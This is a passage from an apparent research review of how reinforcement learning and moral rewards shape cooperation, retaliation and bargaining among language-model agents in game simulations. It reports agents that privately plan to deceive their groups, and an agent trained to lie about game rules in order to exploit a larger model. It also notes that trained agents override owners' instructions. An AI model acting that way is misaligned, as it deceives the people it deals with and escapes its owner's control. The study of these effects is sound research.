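The second setting, Sugarscape, is a simulation without teams in which agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and trade for what they lack. Hsing and colleagues gave every agent a prompt that told it to maximize its own advantage, treat trust as a liability and regard naive people as opportunities. Under this prompt, agents trained only on the Red-Black Game completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the baseline.

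Such transfer is not guaranteed. *Coopshift* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training in five games and found that a cooperative advantage in one-shot choices could disappear in repeated play, because each model then also reacts to its partner's responses. The Sugarscape agents, however, kept trading through live encounters, in a game they had never seen and against their instructions.

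But the trained agents bargained only with copies of themselves. Giving both sides a hostile prompt does not test how an agent handles a hostile partner that lacks its training. The trade success rate also does not measure the terms of each trade, and when copies trade with each other, a bad bargain for one benefits another. If the training can override an instruction to bargain selfishly, an owner who discovers that a partner is cheating may be unable to get the agent to bargain harder by instructing it to.

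In a further set of runs, Hsing and colleagues placed trained agents among neutral ones, which began with no stated values and formed their views through experience. This setup is closer to a meeting with strangers. The trained agents had an altruist's prompt this time, so the runs do not separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. The table shows the share of attempted trades that succeeded, with the last column covering steps 61 to 80 of the simulation.

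| Trained share of population | Trained with neutral | Neutral with neutral | Neutral with neutral, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

The trained agents traded with strangers far more successfully than the strangers traded among themselves. Their effect on how neutral agents treated one another is less clear. With a fifth of the population trained, late trades between neutral agents succeeded less often than in a population with no trained agents, and a clear improvement appears only when half the population is trained. An advocate can address a whole team at once, but a trader has to win over its partners one at a time, and by the time it reaches them, many have been refused often enough to become pessimistic.

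The table does not show who profited. The altruist is prompted to give better terms to anyone worse off and to accept bad deals when a trader is close to starving, so some losses to neutral agents would be intended. A partner that pretended to be starving could get the same terms, and neither set of runs tested the trained agents against an untrained trader with the exploiter's prompt.

### One uncooperative agent

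In Hsing and colleagues' headline result, one agent talked a group into cooperating and raised cooperation by 37 points. When they ran the experiment in reverse, a single uncooperative agent cut a population's cooperation from 62% to 13%, a fall of 49 points. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so the larger fall does not establish that defection spreads more easily than cooperation. But it does show that any cooperative habits the groups had were not robust to an uncooperative agent.

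An independent experiment found a similar weakness. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that differed mainly in the motives they attributed to people who use AI. The antisocial copy learned from accounts of users who exploit others, and the prosocial copy from accounts of users who help. The researchers then placed one of these agents in a group with four ordinary agents, all sharing a resource that overuse would destroy. None of the 15 groups with the antisocial agent kept the resource going for twelve months, and in every run that agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. Of the 15 groups with the prosocial agent, 14 lasted, but the ordinary agents already managed the resource well, so the prosocial agent had little to add. Because one heavy user can deplete the resource without changing anyone's mind,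 the experiment shows that a cooperative group is easy to damage but doesn't show that its members are easily converted.

By contrast, in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model that on its own defected completely joined four Claude agents, with no manager to enforce cooperation, and the group cooperated 99.5% of the time over twenty rounds. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so the Qwen model was responding to the others' behavior, not their identities. A model that defects by default may simply follow the majority, so four cooperative partners can be enough to make it cooperate. They can be useless against an agent that starts with a plan to deceive, like the antisocial agent in the shared-resource experiment.

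Even the fall from 62% to 13% is hard to judge without knowing the opponent, which Hsing and colleagues do not name for this experiment either. If the opponent would have reciprocated, the uncooperative agent destroyed a valuable arrangement. If the opponent always defected, cooperating less was the better choice, since the same payoff calculation, with cooperation spread evenly over the rounds, shows the team's expected loss shrinking from about 122 points to 85. An agent that punishes defectors would try to respond differently in the two cases, but this one was trained not to.

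## Moral rewards that produce conditional or unconditional cooperation

Hsing and colleagues kept their model from retaliating by controlling the examples it learned from. In reinforcement learning, the choice of reward can teach a model either to retaliate or not to. In an early demonstration, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, 2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model is far smaller than those now used as agents, but the rewards are simple enough that one can calculate in advance what each should teach.

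In every round, the model read a payoff table and a reminder of both players' last moves, then chose between the labels action1 (cooperate) and action2 (defect). Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the other player received 0.

### What each reward teaches

Write r for the agent's own payoff in a round and p for its partner's. The four rewards are:

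- Selfish: R = r
- Utilitarian: R = r + p
- Deontological: R = −3 if the agent defects when its partner cooperated in the previous round, and R = 0 otherwise
- Combined: R = r − 3 if the agent defects when its partner cooperated in the previous round, and R = r otherwise

Utilitarian ethics judges an act by its consequences for everyone, and deontological ethics by whether it obeys a rule. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* had already tried rewards based on both theories with simple learning agents in 2023. With Gemma, each version of the reward also subtracted 6 points for any reply that was neither of the two labels.

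When the partner defects, the utilitarian agent gets 0 and the partner gets 4 if the agent cooperates, for a total of 4. If the agent defects too, each gets 1, for a total of 2. Cooperating therefore adds 2 points to the total. It also adds 2 points when the partner cooperates, where the totals are 6 and 4. So this reward should produce an agent that keeps cooperating with an exploiter indefinitely.

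That result depends on the payoffs as well as on summing them. If mutual defection paid 2.5 each instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but two defectors would earn a total of 5, more than the 4 that a cooperator and a defector earn together. The utilitarian reward would then favor defecting against a defector. The agent would retaliate because doing so raised the total, and any protection for its own share would be a side effect.

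Of the partner's past moves, the deontological reward depends only on the most recent. If the partner has just defected, both of the agent's options earn 0, so the agent neither gains nor loses reward by defecting in return. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat therefore both earn the maximum reward.

The table gives the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting in the same round, so a positive number means that cooperating earns more. The figures follow from the formulas and do not depend on the partner's current move.

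| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Combined | +2 | −1 |

The combined reward favors exactly what tit-for-tat does. Its penalty only has to exceed the one point that defecting gains, so a penalty of 3 is more than enough. If the payoffs were ten times as large, defecting would gain 10 points, and a penalty of 3 would be too small to deter it.

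These calculations consider one round at a time. If an agent also weighed later rounds, even the selfish reward would favor cooperating with tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat punishes defection.

### What the model learned

In the main runs, Gemma played against a tit-for-tat opponent and learned to defect when given the selfish reward. Tennant and colleagues call this an equilibrium strategy against tit-for-tat, but it does poorly in a long game. Over ten rounds it earns 13 points, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. Training apparently credited each move with only the points from that round, as in the table.

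The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the deontological reward, the model almost entirely stopped defecting against partners who had just cooperated. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although nothing in the reward favored cooperating with a defector. The habit of cooperating seems to have spread to situations the rule doesn't cover, so the model rarely retaliated even though it was free to.

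With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time and still avoided defecting against cooperators, so its defections must have come mostly after its partner's. This is what one would expect of a reciprocator. If two tit-for-tat players open at random, a quarter of their games settle into constant cooperation, a quarter into constant defection, and half into alternating defection, so on average they cooperate half the time. Of the four rewards, only this one produced an agent that both avoided exploiting cooperators and defended itself. However, two such agents can get stuck in repeated retaliation that neither would have chosen.

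People may also be less willing to use an agent that protects its owner poorly. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for cooperation among language agents, points out that moral fine-tuning helps only if well-meaning users or providers choose to deploy it. An owner whose agent keeps losing to exploiters has a reason to replace it.

Tennant and colleagues also varied the training partner by training two language models against each other. The selfish and deontological rewards gave similar results to before, while the utilitarian and combined agents defected slightly more. A partner that learns can change in response to the agent. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), which used much simpler learners, certain types of moral agent steered selfish ones toward cooperation.

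Other runs used opponents that always defected, always cooperated, or moved at random. Tennant and colleagues plot these results without discussing them, but the formulas show what an agent can learn from each opponent.

- Against a partner that always defects, the deontological reward is 0 for either choice after the first round. The model learns nothing about when to cooperate and should keep whatever habits it had. The combined reward becomes identical to the selfish one and teaches defection.
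- Against a partner that always cooperates, both rewards teach cooperation, but the model never sees a betrayal and so never learns how to answer one.
- A random partner keeps supplying both situations. Tit-for-tat supplies them only until the agent settles into cooperating, after which it has no more defections to learn from.

If the aim is a reciprocator, a random partner may therefore be a better teacher than a reciprocating one.

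In a further experiment, Gemma trained on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for the next 500. Cooperation did not get as high during training as in the runs that used a moral reward throughout, but the two groups of models played similarly in later tests. So later training can largely undo selfish behavior. Presumably, retraining an agent to maximize profit can also undo moral behavior.

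### New games against a random partner

After training, Tennant and colleagues tested the models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, with the options relabeled action3 and action4. The training runs compared different partners, but the partner in every test moved at random, so the tests compared only games and no trained agent faced a held-out exploiter.

These agents see only the previous round, so their strategy consists of how they respond to it. Even a random partner defects often enough to show that response. The utilitarian model essentially always cooperated, whatever its partner had just done. Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, it would average 1.5 points a round and its partner 3.5, while with tit-for-tat in its place each side would average 2.

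Like the Sugarscape traders, the model cooperated against its instructions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) asked it which action it would take to get the highest possible score, according to the prompt reproduced in their conference slides.

The four new games change what cooperation achieves:

- In the stag hunt, cooperating together is best for both players, but cooperating alone is costly.
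- In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so yielding to a determined defector is the agent's best reply.
- In Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to choose the same concert but prefer different ones.
- In defective coordination, both do best if both defect.

Tennant and colleagues measured regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best available moral outcome. Judged by total welfare, all the trained models did better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the other three games. The partner may explain part of that gap, since no agent can coordinate reliably with a player who moves at random. But the utilitarian model kept cooperating even in defective coordination, where cooperating hurts both players. It had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize total welfare, perhaps because cooperation always raised the total in the only game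 it trained on. Tennant and colleagues also suggest that it may have been unable to take its partner's previous move into account.

Cooperation was always labelled action1 in the core training runs, so the models may have partly learned to prefer that label. New labels reduce this concern but do not remove it if the cooperative option again has the lower number.

According to the slides, the deontological policies generalize better than the utilitarian ones. This is partly because the deontological standard is easier to meet. An agent that always cooperates never breaks a rule against defecting in any game, and the utilitarian model kept the deontological rule about as well as the model trained on it. Keeping the rule in a new game is also not evidence that the agent can protect its own interests there.

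Bach or Stravinsky is the closest of the five games to a bargaining problem, and neither of its options is the cooperative one. An agent that always picks the same option either insists on its favorite or gives way, depending on which player it is. A habit of "cooperating" does not help it settle the disagreement.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the training and test scenarios are too alike to establish generalization. The new games did use the same prompt format as the original, with different numbers in the table. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop version of the study, identifies training across many diverse environments as the next step.

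### Transfer beyond the games

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 follow-up, tested for transfer to settings entirely unlike the training. A model fine-tuned only on numerical games without moral language took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training environment's complexity suited the model's ability, and only after training on repeated public goods games. Pairwise reciprocity games, which include the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not produce this reduction.

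One possible reason is that a player in a public goods game can't punish a single partner, because withholding a contribution hurts the whole group. The model may therefore learn more about how its actions affect others and less about how to respond to one player's last move. If so, the training that generalizes best may also give an agent the least practice at responding to exploitative partners. The 35% figure isn't enough to test this, because it measures only the harm the agent does to others.

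### One recipe, two dispositions

The same reward may not even produce the same disposition in two different models. The evidence comes from a model card (the documentation released with a model) from a project called moralgym. Its reward resembles the combined reward. The agent receives its rescaled payoff, minus 0.75 whenever it defects after its partner cooperated. The developers trained Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with this reward. The table shows how often each model then cooperated, depending on the previous round.

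| Previous round | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 94% |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0% | 100% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 100% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Gemma became a strict reciprocator and Mistral an almost unconditional cooperator. Oddly, Mistral's few defections came after mutual cooperation, where the rule forbids them.

The learning method may explain this. Like the method Bergemann and colleagues used, it scores attempts only against one another, so if Mistral cooperates in every attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. The training setup also made the partner's previous move cooperative three times out of four, and training lasted only 70 steps, so the model had few chances to learn that retaliation earns more reward.

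Some Mistral models seem to start out this way. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), the untuned Mistral-Nemo, a different model from the one on the card, never defected when it answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it defected 10% of the time. This rose to only 15% after the researchers flipped the payoffs, because the model assumed that cooperation was best without examining the new numbers.

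The moralgym comparison is only preliminary evidence because it gives one result per model, the two models differ in size as well as developer, and both training and testing used tit-for-tat with invented histories. If the comparison holds up, a developer cannot infer an agent's disposition from its reward and has to test the agent against a defector.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, ran a test of that kind on nine models without special moral training. Each model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games against a partner that always cooperated and against one that always defected. Some versions of the games were neutral, while others gave cooperation a moral meaning, such as honoring a contract, protecting users' privacy or making a safer product. Five of the models appear below.

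| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Match with partner, moral | Survival, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% | 100% |

The match column measures how closely the agent's behavior follows its partner's previous move. Because half the partners always cooperate and half always defect, an agent that always cooperates or always defects scores about 50%, while a perfect reciprocator scores close to 100%. GPT-4o-mini was the most cooperative model in the moral versions and among the least responsive to its partner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated less often but was much more selective.

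Survival is the share of rounds the agent survived among those in which a bad choice could end the game. Claude cooperated more than o3-mini and also survived more often, which is consistent with the idea that whom an agent cooperates with matters as well as how often. This is only suggestive, because the models also differ in other ways. Backmann and colleagues also report relative payoffs, which compare each choice with the most profitable one available against that partner. These can't show whether an agent was exploited, because cooperating lowers the score whether the partner cooperates or defects.

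In the moral settings, reciprocity can also harm third parties, whom a payoff table alone leaves out. In the privacy scenario, two companies decide each month whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. A tit-for-tat company would answer a rival's violation with its own, which protects its market share but violates the privacy of users who had no part in the dispute.

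## Advantage Alignment, a method for training reciprocity

The combined reward that Tennant and colleagues used can teach reciprocity only in a game where moves are labeled as cooperation or defection. Bargaining moves rarely have such labels. Asking for 60 dollars out of 100 may be greedy or modest, depending on what the money is worth to each side. Advantage Alignment needs no labels because it estimates from the payoffs whether an action helped or hurt the partner. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) introduced the method for small game-playing networks. Piche and colleagues then adapted it to language models and tested the trained agents against generous and greedy partners, including one they trained to exploit the agent.

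### Three games and a rule for dividing things

Each game lasts ten rounds. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. This game probably appears many times in language models' training data, so Piche and colleagues leave out its name and call the two moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each agent. At least one kind of item is worth more to one agent than to the other, and the whole collection is worth the same to both. The agents can see all the values but cannot talk. Each requests a number of hats, books and balls without seeing the other's request.

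Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, but adds a conversation. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Neither knows the other's hand, so each sends one message, which may be a lie, before they both make their proposals. After the round they see each other's hands and proposals, so they learn of any lie before the next round.

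Both splitting games use the same proportional rule. If an agent asks for p of the ten items and its partner asks for q, the agent receives

10 × p / max(10, p + q).

If both agents ask for 10, each gets 5. If one asks for 10 and the other for 5, they get about 6.7 and 3.3. If they ask for 3 and 4, each gets what it asked for and the remaining 3 are wasted. Asking for more never reduces an agent's share in the current round, so a greedy agent asks for everything. A cooperative agent asks for all of the items it values more, none of those its partner values more, and half of the rest.

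The table shows what each combination earns per round. The last column lists the greedy agent's points first. The figures for the splitting games are calculated from the rules, assuming that every permitted deal is equally likely and that nobody lies about their hand.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy agent meets cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
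| Split No-Comm | 127.5, 127.5 | 82.5, 82.5 | 141.7, 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50, 50 | 27.5, 27.5 | 52.5, 25 |

Exploiting a cooperator raises an agent's payoff by two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma, but by only 11% in Split No-Comm and 5% in Trust-and-Split. The cooperator still loses about half of its points in both splitting games. The proportional rule also guarantees that every round ends in some division, so negotiations cannot fail. These two games are social dilemmas that resemble bargaining, and they do not test how an agent copes with a partner who would rather have no deal than a modest one.

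### What ordinary training does

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent earns reward only for its own points. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and played against copies of themselves. All became greedy in all three games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started more cooperative than a greedy player and drifted toward defection. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands, then both asked for all ten coins. So this kind of training removes the cooperative habits that a language model picks up from human text, even when the model stays honest.

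### The update rule

An action's advantage is how much better an agent does after taking it than it does on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage with a larger expression:

credit = A(t) + β × γ × B(t) × [γ × A(t−1) + γ² × A(t−2) + …]

- A(t) is the agent's own advantage in the current round t. Without the rest of the formula, this is ordinary training.
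- The bracket adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds. The number γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count for more.
- B(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round, which shows whether the agent's action came with a good or a bad result for the partner.
- β sets the strength of the added term.

If the agent has done well so far, the bracket is positive and the formula favors actions that help the partner. If the agent has done badly, the bracket is negative and the formula favors actions that hurt the partner.

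Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used in Split No-Comm. In round 3 the agent considers a generous action with an advantage of −0.5 for itself and +2 for its partner. It did badly in the first two rounds, with an advantage of −1 in each. The bracket is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1) = −1.71, and the credit is

−0.5 + 1 × 0.9 × 2 × (−1.71) = −3.58.

The training therefore discourages the generous action. If both earlier advantages had been +1, the same action's credit would have been +2.58. The table also includes a greedy action with the opposite effects, +0.5 for the agent and −2 for its partner.

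| The agent's earlier rounds | Credit for the generous action | Credit for the greedy action |
|---|---|---|
| Two gains | +2.58 | −2.58 |
| Neither gain nor loss | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Two losses | −3.58 | +3.58 |

The bracketed term is zero in the first round because there is no history. A generous opening earns credit only if it leads the partner to behave better later, because an agent's advantage includes the points it earns in the rest of the game.

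Duque and colleagues derive the added term from self-interest. They assume that the partner tries to maximize its own return and is more likely to choose actions that are worth more to it. The agent can then influence the partner by changing how much the partner's actions are worth. If the partner's action in round 2 was good for the agent, the agent benefits from making that action more valuable to the partner, which it can do by favoring the partner in round 3. If the action was bad for the agent, harming the partner in round 3 makes it less valuable. Tracing the effect of each later action by the agent on the value of each earlier action by the partner gives the product in the formula. Researchers call such methods opponent shaping, because the agent learns to influence its partner's behavior instead of treating the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

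The partner's payoff therefore matters to the agent only as a way to influence the partner, whereas training on summed rewards credits the agent for that payoff no matter what the partner has done.

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero when both players are in a Nash equilibrium. Two agents that always take everything are in such an equilibrium, because neither gains by becoming generous alone. This points to a weakness in the method, since the added term can't move the agents away from that behavior if training settles there.

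Increasing β doesn't reliably solve this. Piche and colleagues found that when β is too large, agents can raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because their own negative past results multiplied by a negative result for the partner give a positive number. They chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. A developer would presumably have to find a value for each new game.

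Calculating B(t) requires knowing the partner's payoffs. A developer has these when an agent trains against copies of itself, but rarely when it trains against another company's negotiator. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. Its agent predicts how the partner will respond to each possible action, then estimates the partner's payoff by applying its own valuation of the game with the roles swapped. The agent learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own payoff and a hostile policy by subtracting it, and switches between them according to the partner's behavior. In tests with small networks, one such agent induced cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected. The role swap assumes that both sides have the same actions and the same kind of incentives, so the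 method may not suit a buyer and a seller.

### Adapting the method to language models

Calculating an advantage requires an estimate of what the agent earns on average. Small networks usually learn this estimate, but learned estimates have worked poorly with language models. Developers often compare a model's repeated attempts at the same task instead, as Bergemann and colleagues did. In a game of many rounds, a precise comparison would require replaying the rest of the game several times from every point. With four continuations per round, a ten-round game branches into more than a million paths.

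Piche and colleagues use a comparison that takes less computation. They play a group of games from the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so every game in the group has the same hands or item values in the same order. The agent's advantage in round 5 of one game is what it earned from round 5 onward, with later rounds discounted, minus the average of that amount in the group's other games. An agent that receives seven winning hands therefore gets no credit for its luck, because the agents in the other games received the same hands.

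The comparison is still approximate. By round 5 the games have different histories, so an agent may look successful because its partner was already more forgiving. The baseline also affects what the agent can learn about exploitation. If a greedy partner exploits the agent equally in every game of a group, all of the agent's advantages are close to zero, and so is the bracket in the formula. Training then does little to favor retaliation. The agent learns to retaliate only if it is treated worse in some games than in others.

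That requires some variety among its partners. In half of the training games, the agent plays its current self, and in the other half it plays an earlier version from a stored collection. Storing these versions takes little space because Piche and colleagues train only a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. To test whether variety alone was enough, they kept the collection but set β to zero, which removes the added term. The agents did not learn cooperative strategies in any of the three games across three training runs, so the collection alone cannot explain the result.

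### Results by partner

Against copies of itself, the trained agent nearly always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version of the study reported that the agent earned about 86% of the full-cooperation payoff in Split No-Comm, or roughly 110 points a round. In Trust-and-Split, the agents from six of the eight training runs learned to ask for nearly all the coins when they held the winning hand and almost none when they held the losing one, the division that earns the pair the most.

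Trust-and-Split requires conversation, which a fixed script cannot provide, so Piche and colleagues trained partners for it. The greedy partners were trained on their own reward, and the cooperators on summed rewards. The table gives average points per round for each pairing, including two in Split No-Comm where one or both sides follow a fixed script.

| Game | Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
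|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | Summed rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Split No-Comm | Always cooperates | Always greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | Always cooperates | 134 | 102.7 |

Two greedy agents in Trust-and-Split would earn 27.5 each. By Lerer and Peysakhovich's measure of safety, the agent trained on summed rewards therefore scores about −10. The Advantage Alignment agent scores about −1.3, so it gives up very little by being willing to cooperate.

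The agent trained on summed rewards did worse than its generosity alone would explain. If it had given up the coins only when it held the losing hand, it would have earned 25 points. It earned 17.5, so it must also have lost coins in rounds when it held the winning hand. Perhaps it misread messages from a partner that had learned to communicate separately, or the greedy agent misled it.

The 30.0 points that greedy partners earn also suggest how the Advantage Alignment agent protects itself. Piche and colleagues describe its play as tit-for-tat, but a strict version would be easy to exploit here. A greedy agent that asks for all ten coins when it holds the winning hand is doing what a cooperator would do, so its greed shows only when it holds the losing hand. A strict tit-for-tat player would therefore return to cooperation after every round in which its greedy partner held the winning hand.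 If the hands are independent from round to round, it would earn about 26 points and leave the greedy partner about 41. The trained agent earned nearly the same but left its partner only 30, so it probably retaliates for more than one round or is wary from the start.

In examples from the other games, the agent showed different degrees of forgiveness. In a prisoner's dilemma, it answered one defection with one of its own and then cooperated again. In a game of Split No-Comm, it answered one greedy round with two greedy rounds. The earlier version of the study described the agent's play in Split No-Comm as closer to grim trigger, a strategy that never forgives a defection. Prolonged retaliation does little harm against a partner that is always greedy, but it can ruin cooperation with one that makes a single mistake.

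Prompting alone did not reliably provide the same protection. Piche and colleagues prompted a model to play tit-for-tat in every round and explained what cooperation and defection meant in each game. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only had to copy a letter, but failed in the two splitting games. In those games, the model has to work out whether its partner's last proposal was fair given both sides' values, and in Trust-and-Split it also has to work out whether the partner lied. Even a model that followed the Trust-and-Split prompt perfectly would have been open to exploitation by greedy partners, because its instructions were to cooperate after any round in which the partner appeared to cooperate.

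### Training a partner to exploit the agent

Unlike a learned exploiter, these greedy partners did not adapt to the agent. Piche and colleagues therefore also froze one model at a time and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The new agent learned to cheat in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model many times its size. It misstated which hand beats which, then used the false claim to ask for the larger share, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In the game that Piche and colleagues print, GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning covers the arithmetic of the split but not whether its partner might be lying. They found the same weakness in GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. The exploitation began after about 150 training steps and the gap kept widening, although they ran this test only once because of its cost.

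When they froze the Advantage Alignment agent instead, the new agent learned to cooperate with it. Cooperation was the new agent's best response because it lost more from retaliation than it gained by cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the same with their reciprocator in Coins, and the result now extends to agents that bargain in words.

The comparison is strong evidence that the trained agent retaliates effectively, but the splitting games make this fairly easy because a partner gains little by cheating. In Trust-and-Split, a partner who cooperates with the agent earns about 50 points a round. If the agent never retaliated and believed every lie, the partner could average only 55, by taking 100 points with the winning hand and 10 with the losing one. If the agent retaliates, a greedy partner earns about 30. The prisoner's dilemma offers a much larger temptation, because defecting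 against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3.

A cheater's small gain can also come with a large loss for its victim. A partner that lied successfully in every round would gain those 5 points while reducing the agent's payoff from 50 to zero. The agent's payoff is therefore a better sign of exploitation in this game than the exploiter's payoff.

Even a partner that seems to have learned to cooperate may cheat at the end. The training games always last ten rounds, and nobody can retaliate after the last one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 points instead of 30 and leaves the agent with 27. An average reward close to the cooperative level would not rule this out. (Piche and colleagues report that fixed and random game lengths led to similar results in training, which suggests that their agents may not have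 learned to exploit the ending.)

### What the agent takes from cooperators

The Advantage Alignment agent earned more than its unconditionally cooperative partners in both splitting games, by 44.9 to 37.1 in Trust-and-Split and by 134 to 102.7 in Split No-Comm. In Split No-Comm it also earned more than the 127.5 points it would have received under full cooperation, so better coordination alone cannot explain its lead. The agent is therefore more aggressive toward harmless partners than its reputation for reciprocity suggests.

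Part of the gap may come from failed training runs. The results are averages over eight runs, and in each splitting game two of the eight ended with the same payoff as an agent that always takes everything. If those two treated cooperators as such an agent would, removing them from the average shows how the other six behaved.

| Against a cooperator | All eight runs | Other six runs, estimated |
|---|---|---|
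| Trust-and-Split: agent, partner | 44.9, 37.1 | 43.0, 43.6 |
| Split No-Comm: agent, partner | 134, 102.7 | 131.4, 114.2 |

On this estimate, the two greedy runs account for the whole difference in Trust-and-Split. The six successful agents treated cooperators fairly there, though both sides still earned less than the 50 points available. In Split No-Comm, the greedy runs account for nearly half of the gap, but the successful agents still took about 17 points more than cooperators did.

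The formula may help explain why. An unconditional cooperator treats the agent equally well in every game, so its cooperation doesn't raise the agent's advantages above average. The bracket stays near zero, leaving the agent's own advantage, which favors taking a little more. This problem doesn't arise with a partner that reciprocates, because it treats the agent worse after the agent has been greedy. If so, the baseline weakens reciprocation toward a constant cooperator for the same reason it weakens retaliation against a constant exploiter. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the agents may instead have had too little experience with unconditional cooperators during training.

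### Failed runs and familiar partners

On these figures, a developer who trains one agent with this method has about a one in four chance of getting a greedy one in the splitting games. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the eight runs was unstable. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a mismatch between the software that generates the model's replies and the software that trains it. The two begin to assign different probabilities to the same replies, which corrupts the updates. The model's language then drifts, and the model stops following the required format. Such failures are easy to catch because they show up in the agent's payoff against a copy of itself. A developer can discard the run and train again, so the failures make the method more expensive but not necessarily less safe.

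A more serious concern is that the method may not work with every model. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo, another family of open models, training diverged. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), an independent team, rebuilt the original small-network version to compare it with their own method. It failed to reproduce the published result for the prisoner's dilemma in any of six runs. Duque and colleagues had not released their code for that experiment or printed its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to guess at both. Their failure suggests that success depends on details that are hard to recover from the original paper, though it does not show that the original result was wrong.

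The tests also included few unfamiliar partners. Most partners came from the same base model as the agent, so they shared much of its vocabulary and habits. Each trained agent met only the opponent from the run with the same number, so no Advantage Alignment agent met one from a different run. The high payoffs between copies are therefore self-play results. Two separately trained reciprocators might misread each other and retaliate back and forth for a long time, and the study has no cross-play test that would reveal this.

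Other model families can behave in ways that a reciprocator has never seen. Affonso found that LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. In the extreme case, such a partner always does the opposite of the agent's last move. If a tit-for-tat agent and this partner both start by cooperating, they repeat a four-round cycle: both cooperate, the partner defects alone, both defect, and the agent defects alone. Each averages 2.25 points a round in this prisoner's dilemma, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, although neither has tried to exploit the other. An agent that kept cooperating would do worse, because the partner would defect in every round after the first.

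With more than two players, retaliation can also fall on the wrong partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to several partners by multiplying the sum of the other players' advantages in the current round by the agent's own past advantages. Those past advantages are combined into a single number that doesn't show which partner was responsible for them. If one of four partners exploits the agent and the other three cooperate, the formula discourages actions that help any of the four.

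The method still did well in the one large game that Duque and colleagues tried. Five copies of their agent shared an orchard with two exploiters, and the apples stopped growing back wherever the players picked too many. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, while no other method passed 0.94. However, that score comes from the best of ten training runs, and five of the seven players were copies that could rely on one another.

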